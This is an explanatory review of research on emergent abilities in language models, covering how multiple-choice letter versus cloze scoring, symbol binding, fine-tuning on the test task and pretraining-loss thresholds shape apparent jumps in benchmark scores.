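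GPT-3 scored about half as high as Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, which the paper describes as GPT-3 with further training. That training changed letter scores far more than cloze scores. On OpenBookQA, the best cloze score was 57.4% for GPT-3, 58.4% for InstructGPT and 65.6% for Codex. The letter scores, in the same order, were 41.4%, 77.4% and 83.0%.

According to the paper, Codex's further training consisted only of Python code. Code contains few science facts but many names and index numbers that stand for something else, so the paper suggests training on it may teach symbol binding. Training on code can't be enough by itself, because a version of GPT-2 with extra training on code did little better than GPT-2.

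Researchers have traced part of this process inside models. Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Lieberum and colleagues searched for the components that directly raised the right letter's score above those of the other letters, using six MMLU subjects on which the model did well. Just 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. The most informative group, which they call "correct letter" heads, appears to work roughly as follows:

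1. An earlier head carries information from the text of the right option to the last token of the prompt.
2. The correct letter head uses this information to look for a position in the list, such as the second item.
3. It finds the label at that position and copies it to the output, which raises that letter's probability.

This account is incomplete. The internal signal for "second item" was weaker when random letters replaced A to D, and weaker still with numbers.

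Copying also works only if the label in the list is the same token that the scorer checks. Most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space, so Gu and colleagues put a space before each label. This spacing could affect the score even though it has nothing to do with knowledge.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, located the step where a model chooses a letter by swapping its internal states. They ran the model on a question with the correct option at A, then again with that option at B. Then they repeated the first run but replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output from the second run. If the answer changed from A to B, that layer's output contained the choice of letter. In a version of Olmo tuned to follow instructions, the decisive layer was the 24th of 32, and a single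 attention head caused most of the effect.

When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the same model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. It switched to the right labels only at layer 29. A small Qwen model showed the same pattern. This may explain why unusual labels lower some models' scores.

Models also seem to identify the right option and find its letter at different points in the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on two models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Probes are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal states. Right after the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, the probe could still predict the chosen option's position at that point, but not its letter. The letter became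 readable only close to where the model gives its answer.

The format explanation depends on this separation, but the evidence has two gaps. First, changing the early signal had almost no effect on the answer, so the model may not use it in that form. Second, both models could already answer by letter. To show that a model scoring at chance has completed the first step and fails at the second, researchers would need to run the same probes on an early checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training).

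### When models learn to use letters

Wiegreffe and colleagues built a test that requires little except symbol binding. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. All the models they studied scored 100% when allowed to write the colour itself.

The base version of Olmo 0724 7B, a later relative of the model that Gu and colleagues followed, went from near chance to nearly 100% on this test between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. At that stage it still did poorly on harder exams. Lieberum and colleagues gave the Chinchilla models a similar test, and only the largest scored above chance.

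The format explanation attributes some of the jump in exam scores to a jump in a narrower skill, which also needs explaining. The scoring rule may be part of the explanation. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, Olmo ranked the right letter first by only a small margin, and the margin kept growing with more training. Scoring by accuracy could therefore have made a gradual separation of the letters look sudden. Continuous scores from checkpoints between 80,000 and 100,000 steps would show how gradual the change was.

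Lieberum and colleagues suspect that only large models can answer by letter mainly because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is hard for a network. Two small models support this, since StableLM2-1.6B can answer by letter and so can the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which Wiegreffe and colleagues studied. If Lieberum and colleagues are right, the model size at which letter scores rise above chance depends heavily on how much exam-like text developers include in the training data.

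Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, found that even after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, models' answers still depended on how the options were presented. They attributed this mainly to weak symbol binding and reduced the bias by also training the models on the text of the options.

Passing the colour test does not guarantee that a model can use letters on every exam. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that if a model passes it and still does badly on HellaSwag, the cause is HellaSwag's difficulty, not symbol binding. But OLMo-7B-0424 scored 50.0% on HellaSwag by letter and 80.1% by cloze, so it could answer many of the questions it missed by letter when the format changed. Connecting a letter with the word "yellow" may be easier than connecting it with a long sentence.

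### Knowledge or a sense of the likelier phrase

An above-chance cloze score shows that a model tends to give right options higher scores than wrong ones. A model with no knowledge of the subject could do this if the right options read more naturally than the wrong ones, even without the question. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) raises this concern about HellaSwag, arguing that the test loses its validity if a model can pick the right ending from its grammar or plausibility alone.

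PMI offers a partial check, because it compares each option's probability with and without the question. If the question made no difference, every option would score zero and the model would be guessing. On MMLU, the eight models with near-chance letter scores got between 32.3% and 42.1% with PMI, about the same as with length normalisation. A preference for common phrases therefore can't explain their results. On HellaSwag, the 13-point drop under PMI is what we would expect if some right endings sound natural in any context. The drop doesn't prove this, because a bare "Answer:" is also a strange lead-in to the second half of a story.

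PMI does not distinguish knowledge from association. A model that links "mammal" with "dog" gets credit when the question asks for a mammal, but may also choose "dog" when the question asks which animal is not a mammal. ARC-Challenge partly guards against this because it includes only questions that simple programs based on text retrieval and word co-occurrence answered wrongly. The weak models still beat chance on it when scored by cloze, so they must have learned something beyond the associations those programs could find, though a neural network can learn much subtler associations.

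The scores also imply only modest knowledge. If a model either can answer a question or guesses at random among four options, a score of s means that it can answer (s − 0.25)/0.75 of the questions without guessing. On ARC-Challenge with cloze scoring, that share would be 9% for Pythia-1B and 33% for Falcon-7B. On MMLU, OLMo-7B's share would be 21% with cloze scoring and 4% with letter scoring.

The most direct control is to remove the question and measure how far the score falls. *Models Know Models Best* cites earlier research in which models still scored misleadingly high on multiple-choice tests when part or all of the question was missing. This control would be especially useful for early checkpoints, where the only evidence of hidden knowledge may be a cloze score a few points above chance.

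Cloze scores can also be too low, because a model that can identify the right answer may still lose credit for the way the test writes it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* tested Codex on options with random capital letters, which leave the facts unchanged but make the text improbable. On OpenBookQA, the PMI score fell from 65.2% to 49.6%, while the letter score fell only from 82.4% to 79.8%.

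The letter score also reflects more than knowledge, because a model that sees all the options can rule out the bad ones. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* points out that when none of the options is good, a model gets credit just for avoiding the worst. When a strong model does better by letter than by cloze, the difference may reflect both knowledge that cloze missed and skill at taking multiple-choice exams.

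### Questions that need their options

Some questions have no cloze version, such as those with options like "none of the above". Another example is "Which of these numbers is the largest?" with the options 12, 35, 8 and 27. A model that can't see the list has no reason to continue with 35. Having many such questions in a test limits cloze scores, which is one reason why strong models do worse in that format.

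The wording of a question does not always show whether answering it requires the list of choices. "Which item is used for protection from chemical splashing?" seems to refer to a list, but a reader could correctly answer "safety goggles" without seeing one.

*Models Know Models Best* investigated which format suits which task, using 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. These are the average scores with no solved examples in the prompt:

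| Benchmark | Letter | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande (fill in the blank) | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Models did better with letters on benchmarks that ask questions and better with cloze on those that ask for a continuation or a missing word. The paper's explanation is that language models are trained to continue text. The pattern held for nearly all 22 models, including ones that were good at answering MMLU by letter. A model can therefore answer well by letter on one exam and do little better than chance that way on another, so the share f in the formula depends on both the model and the task.

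The size of each gap depends on the prompt. In the paper's example of an MMLU cloze prompt, the answer follows the question with no "Answer:" between them. The paper also divides each answer's score by its number of tokens on every benchmark, although PMI gave much higher OpenBookQA scores in tests by Gu and colleagues. Either choice could understate how well cloze works on questions. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped more in the less suitable format, but a clear gap often remained even with ten.

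The researchers then tried to choose a format for each question. They first wrote grammatical rules that assigned the cloze format to questions that an option could turn into a complete sentence, and trained a small classifier to apply them. Scores were worse on eight of nine benchmarks than when every question in a benchmark used whichever format was better for it overall. The average loss on OpenBookQA was 17 points. Models evidently answer many questions that look like unfinished sentences better when they choose a letter.

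A second classifier learned from the models' own results in each format. It raised average scores by 7.4 points on PIQA, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 5.7 on HellaSwag. The paper concludes that a model's behaviour is a better guide to the right format than human judgement.

These gains may have a simpler cause, because the paper lists the index of the answer among the classifier's inputs. If this means the position of the right answer, the classifier could exploit a model's bias towards one letter. If a model always answers A on PIQA, which has two options per question, the classifier could choose letter format whenever A is right, which guarantees a correct response, and cloze format otherwise. Llama 3.2 1B scores 76.7% on PIQA by cloze, so this strategy would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.767, or 88.4%, which is exactly the figure the paper reports. On HellaSwag, with four options and a cloze score of 62.8%,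 it would score 72.1%, and the reported figure is 71.8%. The differences between benchmarks in the table don't depend on this classifier, but its gains are poor evidence that individual questions have a format that suits them.

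## Fine-tuning every model on the task before testing it

Cloze format removes the answer letters, but it doesn't suit questions that need their options or tests like GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. The other way to test the format explanation is to fine-tune every model to answer in the required format before comparing scores. If a small model fails only because of the format, fine-tuning it on similar questions should raise its score.

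In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the task before testing them. After fine-tuning, the jumps in performance on MMLU and GSM8K appeared in much smaller models. However, fine-tuning can teach the subject as well as the answer format, and the case that format explains the original jumps is much stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K.

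### Newer models and older models

In the paper, "training on the test task" means any use of knowledge about a test in training a model. It differs from contamination, in which the test questions get into the training data. For example, a developer can train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions, none of them from MMLU.

Developers began describing such practices in their technical reports in late 2023. The makers of Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 1.7 added instruction data (requests paired with good responses) to pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's training text to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly based on how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. All of these still count as base models, and the team considers the practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

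They therefore divided the 56 models at November 2023 and asked whether the newer ones scored higher for the same training compute, which they estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. They fitted this formula to the scores:

score = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N

Here r is the chance level, C is compute, and c is the logarithm of the compute at the point of emergence. Below that point the middle term is zero and the score stays at chance. Above it, the score rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead.

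With invented values of c = 22, α = 0.15 and θ = 0.07, and logarithms to base 10, an older model would score 25% on a four-option test with 10²¹ FLOPs of compute and 40% with 10²³. A newer model with 10²³ FLOPs would score 47%. The formula gives newer models the same lead even below the point of emergence, where all models should score at chance. This matters little in practice, because the smallest newer model used about 7·10²¹ FLOPs.

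The actual lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models for three passes over the same practice material:

- For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks.
- For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions (200 million tokens) from two collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math.

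After fine-tuning, the older and newer models differed by only half a point on each test. The older models had gained far more, and many that had scored at chance made double-digit improvements. Models trained with more compute still scored higher, and the formula explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning might have made the groups score about the same by damaging the newer models. Several of them, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, did get worse at first, so the team cut their learning rate tenfold. As a check on MMLU, the team tried five learning rates for each newer model and used the best one, while leaving the older models at their original settings. The newer models still led by only half a point.

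The team also produced the gap deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the older models. These copies outscored the untouched originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the task reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

The November 2023 cutoff seems to be a proxy for differences in training data, most of which isn't public. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models by language instead, those trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than those trained mainly on English, and fine-tuning removed this gap too. The bilingual group includes several older models, such as Baichuan and InternLM.

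### Changing the format and changing the metric

Fine-tuning a model on practice questions changes it, so the results don't clearly show what it could do before. The same paper also includes a comparison that avoids this problem by changing only the test and leaving the models as they are.

The leaderboard that the team followed scores ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in cloze format and MMLU in letter format. The team ran all three tests in both formats. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between newer and older models at equal compute. No gap below two points is statistically significant.

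| Test | Cloze | Letter | Letter, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Newer models led only when they had to answer with a letter. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because if they had memorised the ARC and HellaSwag questions, they should have led in cloze format too. The last column shows results after fine-tuning on the exam questions collected for MMLU. This also closed the gap between newer and older models on HellaSwag, although exam questions seem unlikely to teach a model to continue HellaSwag's short texts.

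Cloze compresses the scores of strong models, which could hide a difference in knowledge, but the compression seems too small to explain the 0.8-point cloze lead that Gu and colleagues found. Across the 15 models they tested, MMLU scores spanned about 53 points by letter and 30 by cloze. At that ratio, a 7-point lead by letter that came from knowledge should be about 4 points by cloze. They conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, and not necessarily because they know more.

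The same test runs also separate the metric explanation from the format explanation, because the team varied the metric and the format independently.

| MMLU | Scored by accuracy | Scored by Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Letter format | Jump | Jump |
| Cloze format | Smoother rise | Not reported |

Switching from letters to cloze smoothed the curve even with accuracy as the score, as expected if the letters had created the jump. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not remove the jump, as it should have if accuracy had created it by hiding steady progress. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag behaved in the same way. In letter format, both jumped at around 10²² to 10²³ FLOPs with either accuracy or the Brier score, and neither jumped in cloze format.

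The Brier score can stay flat in multiple-choice format, likely because a model that can't use the answer letters gets the same score however much it knows. In cloze format, individual questions pass the accuracy threshold at different times, so the total score can rise gradually.

This is the best evidence so far that the two explanations differ in practice as well as in principle. It applies to multiple-choice tests answered by letter and doesn't overturn the arithmetic results, where the model writes the answer and exact match hides partial progress. The team judged the jumps and the smoothness from plots and gives no measure of how much smoother the cloze results are, which weakens the comparison.

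The plots also mix model families. According to the paper's list of models, every older model with less compute than the fitted point of emergence on MMLU, 1.3·10²² FLOPs, is a Pythia model. EleutherAI trained Pythia on a curated collection of texts that probably contains few exam questions, and all the Pythia models scored at chance, including the 12-billion-parameter one, which lies above the fitted point. Part of the jump in the older models' scores may therefore come from the change of family rather than from scale. A difference in training data would still be appearing as an ability, but the exact location of the jump would be less meaningful.

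### The jump moves to smaller models

To see how fine-tuning affects the point of emergence, the team saved copies of the older models during the process and tested each copy. Each time, they fitted both the formula above, which gives the point of emergence, and a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the straight line explains.

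| Test | Practice examples | Point of emergence (FLOPs) | R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3·10²² | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6·10²¹ | 0.80 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1·10²¹ | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6·10²⁰ | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2·10²² | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1·10²¹ | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2·10²¹ | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3·10²¹ | 0.86 |

Fine-tuning lowered the point of emergence on MMLU from about the scale of Pythia-6.9B to that of Pythia-410M, a 23-fold reduction in compute. The metric was accuracy throughout. A forecaster with only small models could have extrapolated usefully from their scores after fine-tuning, but not before, when they all scored at chance.

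Even after fine-tuning on 64,000 questions, the jump didn't vanish completely. Two Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, still lay below the fitted point of emergence. The straight line fits well partly because little of the flat stretch remains within the range of model sizes tested. There were no smaller models to test, so these data can't show whether more fine-tuning would lower the point further.

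Fine-tuning changed comparisons between model families just as much. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked much better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and larger Pythia models seemed no better than smaller ones. After fine-tuning, the three families followed nearly the same trend. The larger Pythia models had evidently already learned something useful for the test that had not been reflected in their letter scores before fine-tuning.

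### Forecasting the point of emergence

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used models from a single family, so a change of family can't explain the jump. The models were versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's first Llama models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The team tested checkpoints from each training run to cover many levels of ability. They measured scale by pretraining loss, because checkpoints of different sizes with the same loss got similar scores.

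Fine-tuning again moved the point of emergence towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. The team wanted to use this relationship to predict the point of emergence in the ordinary few-shot test. If the point moves regularly as the data increase, a forecaster can fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data and extrapolate to almost no data, which is the few-shot case.

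They described the score as a flat line with a bend:

score = A·max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score of a model that is guessing, E is the loss at which scores start to rise, and A is the slope after that. A higher E means that weaker models succeed. The emergence law then makes E depend on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k·(log D)^a + C

The constants k, a and C come from the fine-tuned models' scores. Setting D to the number of solved examples in the prompt gives the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

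For the main test, the researchers fitted the law using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, all of which scored at or close to chance without fine-tuning. They then used the larger models to find the bend's actual location. In a second test, they also removed the later 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed.

| Task | Loss at emergence | Forecast | Compute needed for emergence, relative to the best model in the earliest successful forecast |
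|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.855 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 2.006 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.830 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 1.833 | 1.769 | 2.3 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. This is a generous margin, since 0.1 is the difference between the Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 34 billion parameters in Meta's published loss curves. The four forecasts in the table had errors of 0.003 to 0.064.

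The method was also sensitive to its input data. Leaving out the last checkpoint raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985, and leaving out the two largest sets of fine-tuning data raised the error on MMLU from 0.041 to 1.017. Errors of that size make a forecast useless, and a forecaster working on a future model might not notice them because they wouldn't know the true answer.

A factor of four is small next to the thousandfold range of OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, but OpenAI needed problems that small models sometimes solved, while Snell's team started from models that were mostly guessing. The team also tried to forecast performance on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 0.16% of them, and the team estimated that a model trained in the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to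 500 billion. Meta never released such a model, so they couldn't check the forecast.

Snell and colleagues also scored the OpenLLaMA models by log-probability instead of accuracy, and the jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained. This agrees with the Brier result for the 56 models. It shows that the metric didn't cause the jumps. It doesn't show whether the answer letters did, because Snell's team didn't test cloze format.

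It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the jump. Fine-tuning might bring out an ability the model already has, or it might speed up a real change inside the network.

### Format first, skill later

If a model learns the answer format faster than the skill, the amount of fine-tuning it needs should help show which one it lacked. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a simple mathematical model that distinguishes eliciting an ability a language model already has from teaching it a new one. The two cases can look identical before fine-tuning because the language model fails in both.

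An answer format contains little information. Once a model has seen a few answers that begin with "The answer is", it can predict those words every time. But the number that follows is different for every problem, and predicting it requires the skill being tested. Donoway's team points out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One solved example is enough to rule out two of these, and a model that can already add then has nothing more to learn.

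Their model of learning adds two losses, one for format and one for skill, and each falls in a straight line to zero. With invented numbers, the format loss might start at 1 and reach zero after 50 examples, while the skill loss might start at 2 and reach zero after 5,000.

| Examples so far | Format loss | Skill loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 2.49 |
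| 50 | 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 500 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first 50 examples remove a third of the total loss, but almost none of that reduction comes from improved skill at the task. Someone who stopped training there might mistake it for a gain in skill.

Excess description length (EDL) is a way to tell the two apart:

EDL = (sum of the losses on the n training examples, each measured before the model trains on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

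EDL measures how much the model learned from the examples that also helps with new ones. In the table's scenario, EDL per example is about 0.51 if training stops after 50 examples, 0.15 after 500 and 1.0 after 5,000. It falls once the model has the format, because the model learns nothing more about the format from further examples, and rises again as the skill develops. If the model had the skill from the start, the figures would be 0.50, 0.05 and 0.005. A second rise suggests that fine-tuning taught the model the skill, while a steady fall suggests that it elicited a skill the model already had.

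Donoway and colleagues present this as an illustration and acknowledge that format and skill are harder to separate in real learning. They also preview experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks that show the two patterns, and *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, for comparable performance. They advise researchers who want to measure skill to compute the loss only on the answer itself or to teach the format beforehand.

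The MMLU results for the 56 models don't fit the simplest version of this account. If the format took only a few dozen examples to learn, most of the shift in the point of emergence should have come within the first 6,400. But those examples lowered it by a factor of 2.3, and the next 9,600 lowered it by another factor of 5. Part of the delay occurred because the team raised the learning rate gradually over the first 50 steps, with 64 examples per step, which reduced the effect of half of the first 6,400 examples.

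The type of format may explain the rest of the delay. A model can start a reply with "The answer is" by copying a phrase, but to answer by letter it has to find the right option and then its label, which OLMo learned to do only after long pretraining. Slow improvement during fine-tuning could therefore mean that a model is learning the subject or that it is learning a difficult format.

### What the practice taught

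The fine-tuning data suggest that the models improved mainly by learning the answer format. For MMLU, the data consisted of questions from other benchmarks, and their 30 million tokens are about a ten-thousandth of the 300 billion that each Pythia model was pretrained on. These questions probably include some facts that MMLU also tests, but they seem unlikely to have taught enough law, medicine and history to explain the gains across 57 subjects. The cloze results, which involve no fine-tuning, also support this interpretation.

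MMLU has no formal training set, so Snell's team fine-tuned models on its test questions and evaluated them on its validation questions. Both sets cover the same 57 subjects, so a model could learn facts from the test questions that help it answer the validation questions. The shift the team found on MMLU is therefore weaker evidence about format than the shift in the 56-model study.

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four, so the models had practised answering with A to D but hardly ever with the later letters. Practice reduced the newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro only from 3.6 points to 2.4. When Dominguez-Olmedo's team randomly deleted six wrong options from each question, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. Knowledge of a subject shouldn't depend on the number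 of options, so much of what the older models gained seems to have been skill with the letters A to D.

For GSM8K, however, six hundred thousand solved problems teach school mathematics as well as how to lay out a solution. The point of emergence fell by a factor of 3.2 as the number of examples rose from 64,000 to 320,000, long after a model should have learned to finish with a number in the right place. The five solved examples in the prompt had also already shown the models how to lay out a solution. At least some of the later improvement therefore probably came from learning mathematics.

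The disappearance of the newer models' 19-point lead after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the lead came from format or from mathematical ability. If their developers had included many mathematics problems in pretraining, the newer models would have learned both the format and some mathematics from them. Fine-tuning the older models on the same kind of problems would then close the gap whichever of the two had caused it. GSM8K has no cloze version to serve as a control, and the team doesn't report how often the scorer failed to find an answer in a model's output. That figure, before and after fine-tuning, would show how much of the gain could have come from format.

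On the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, fine-tuning reduced the lead only slightly, from 1.6 points to 1.3. The team suggests this is because these problems contain much more LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, than the fine-tuning data did. Training on school mathematics may also not prepare models for competition problems, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

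Snell's team found that fine-tuning slightly raised the scores of even the weakest models. They think these models had mostly learned which answers are common, rather than how to lay out an answer or do the mathematics. Always giving the most frequent answer in GSM8K's training set gets 2.6% of the test questions right.

Another clue is how few numbers fine-tuning has to adjust. On MMLU, Snell's team tried a restricted form of fine-tuning called LoRA at its lowest setting, rank 1. In a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 16 million numbers separately, while rank-1 LoRA controls the whole change with 8,000. Rank-1 LoRA still moved the point of emergence about as far as full fine-tuning did. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance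 gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes, roughly the text of two or three short exam questions. An update that small can't contain many new facts, so most of what the model gains from it must already have been in the model. The update could get the model to use the expected answer format, but it could equally prompt the model to use a skill it has but rarely applies, such as working through a problem in steps. Showing that fine-tuning elicited an ability rather than taught it therefore doesn't show whether the improvement was in format or skill.

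Changing the prompt has a much weaker effect than changing the parameters. Snell's team found that the point of emergence on MMLU was the same whether the prompt had no solved examples or five. Training a short sequence of artificial tokens to go in front of each question did not move it either, although this did help models that had already passed the point. If the weaker models had failed only because they didn't reply with a letter, five examples should have fixed that. They seem to have lacked the ability to pick the correct letter, which a few examples don't provide. Snell's team notes that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might do more.

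Part of the evidence that fine-tuning teaches models mathematics, rather than only eliciting what they already know, is how long the gains continue. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* favours the elicitation view but gives the OpenMathInstruct 2 dataset as a counterexample, because scores kept improving up to 14.3 million fine-tuning examples. No answer format takes that many examples to learn. However, most of the gain may still have come near the beginning of the run.

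A better control would fine-tune the older models on the test's format without its subject matter. For MMLU, researchers could use lettered multiple-choice questions that anyone can answer from the prompt, such as the earlier one about the colour of corn. If 64,000 of these moved the point of emergence as far as 64,000 exam questions did, the exam content would have contributed almost nothing to the shift. For GSM8K, they could use trivial sums set out like full solutions. Neither team ran this experiment, which would need no new models because the Pythia and OpenLLaMA checkpoints are public.

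## Pretraining-loss thresholds: jumps that remain under continuous scores

Fine-tuning moved the jumps on MMLU and GSM8K to smaller models without removing them, and Snell and colleagues found that the MMLU jump also remained when they measured log-probability instead of accuracy. The best evidence that such jumps are more than scoring effects comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They trained 31 language models and found four benchmarks on which scores stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. When they rescored two of the four with continuous metrics, the jumps remained. Both are multiple-choice exams, though, and the team reports no cloze version of either. The results are good evidence that something in the models changes at that loss, but weaker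 evidence that the change is in their knowledge.

### Twelve benchmarks plotted against loss

A small model trained on a lot of text can predict text as well as a larger model trained on less. Du and colleagues therefore plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. They gave all their models the same tokenizer, basic architecture and mixture of English and Chinese text, because losses are only comparable if these match.

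Their three main models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. The team tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were each trained separately on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

| English and Chinese benchmarks | Task | Answer | Scores as the loss falls |
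|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, NLPCC-KBQA | Factual questions from memory | Short free text | Improve from the start |
| HellaSwag, ClozeT | Likeliest continuation of a text | Multiple choice | Improve from the start |
| RACE, C3 | Questions about an article | Multiple choice | Improve from the start |
| WinoGrande, CLUEWSC | What a pronoun refers to | Multiple choice | Improve from the start |
| MMLU, C-Eval | Exams in many subjects | Multiple choice | At chance until about 2.2 |
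| GSM8K, GSM8K-Chinese | Word problems with written-out steps | Number | At chance until about 2.2 |

A small test set can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. With that many, a model that guesses will score within about 0.7 points of 25% about 95% of the time. But once the loss fell below 2.2, scores climbed gradually, so the charts show a bend rather than a sudden jump.

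The team was surprised that the bend came at about the same loss on all four benchmarks. This may be true only of their models. In the OpenLLaMA models that Snell and colleagues tested, GSM8K scores rose above chance at a higher loss than MMLU scores did.

Only the three main models crossed the threshold, so the estimate of its location depends on three training runs. Du and colleagues checked their wider claim, that loss predicts scores, on Meta's LLaMA models and Pythia. They could not use either to test the threshold, because even the largest Pythia model was at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints.

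### Emergence defined by loss

From these results the team derived a new definition. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. If L is the loss and η the threshold, then

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. Since loss depends on model size, the definition also implies a size at which the ability appears. Suppose, with invented constants, that a model with N parameters has a loss of 1.8 + (10⁸/N)^0.3 and that η is 2.2. A 1-billion-parameter model then has a loss of 2.30 and scores at chance, while a 10-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.05 and scores above it. The ability appears at about 2.1 billion parameters.

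Defining emergence by model size leaves out differences in training. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. Pretraining loss reflects the extra training, but the two models learned from different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable. A definition based on loss therefore works best within one family of models. Du and colleagues suggest comparing families by their loss on a shared public text, with an adjustment for vocabulary size.

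The definition also doesn't specify what counts as having an ability. OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU scores rose above chance later in training in the letter format than in the cloze format, so testing by letter would put the threshold at a lower loss.

### A Brier score that falls while the model guesses

Schaeffer and colleagues made LaMDA's jumps on BIG-Bench disappear by switching to the Brier score. Du and colleagues object that this score can improve substantially even if a model learns nothing about which options are right.

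Their counterexample uses four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread over A, B, C and D. One model always puts all its probability on A. It scores 0 on the quarter of questions it gets right and 2 on the rest, where it is off by 1 on both A and the correct option, so its average is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Another model always gives each option 25%, and scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. Both models are right a quarter of the time, if the second breaks ties at random.

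Two hypothetical models in between show how smooth the improvement can look, and the last is an example of a model that can tell the options apart.

| Probabilities on every question | Accuracy | Average probability of the right option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.00, others 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| A 0.70, others 0.10 each | 25% | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| A 0.40, others 0.20 each | 25% | 0.25 | 0.78 |
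| 0.25 each | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Right option 0.40, others 0.20 each | 100% | 0.40 | 0.48 |

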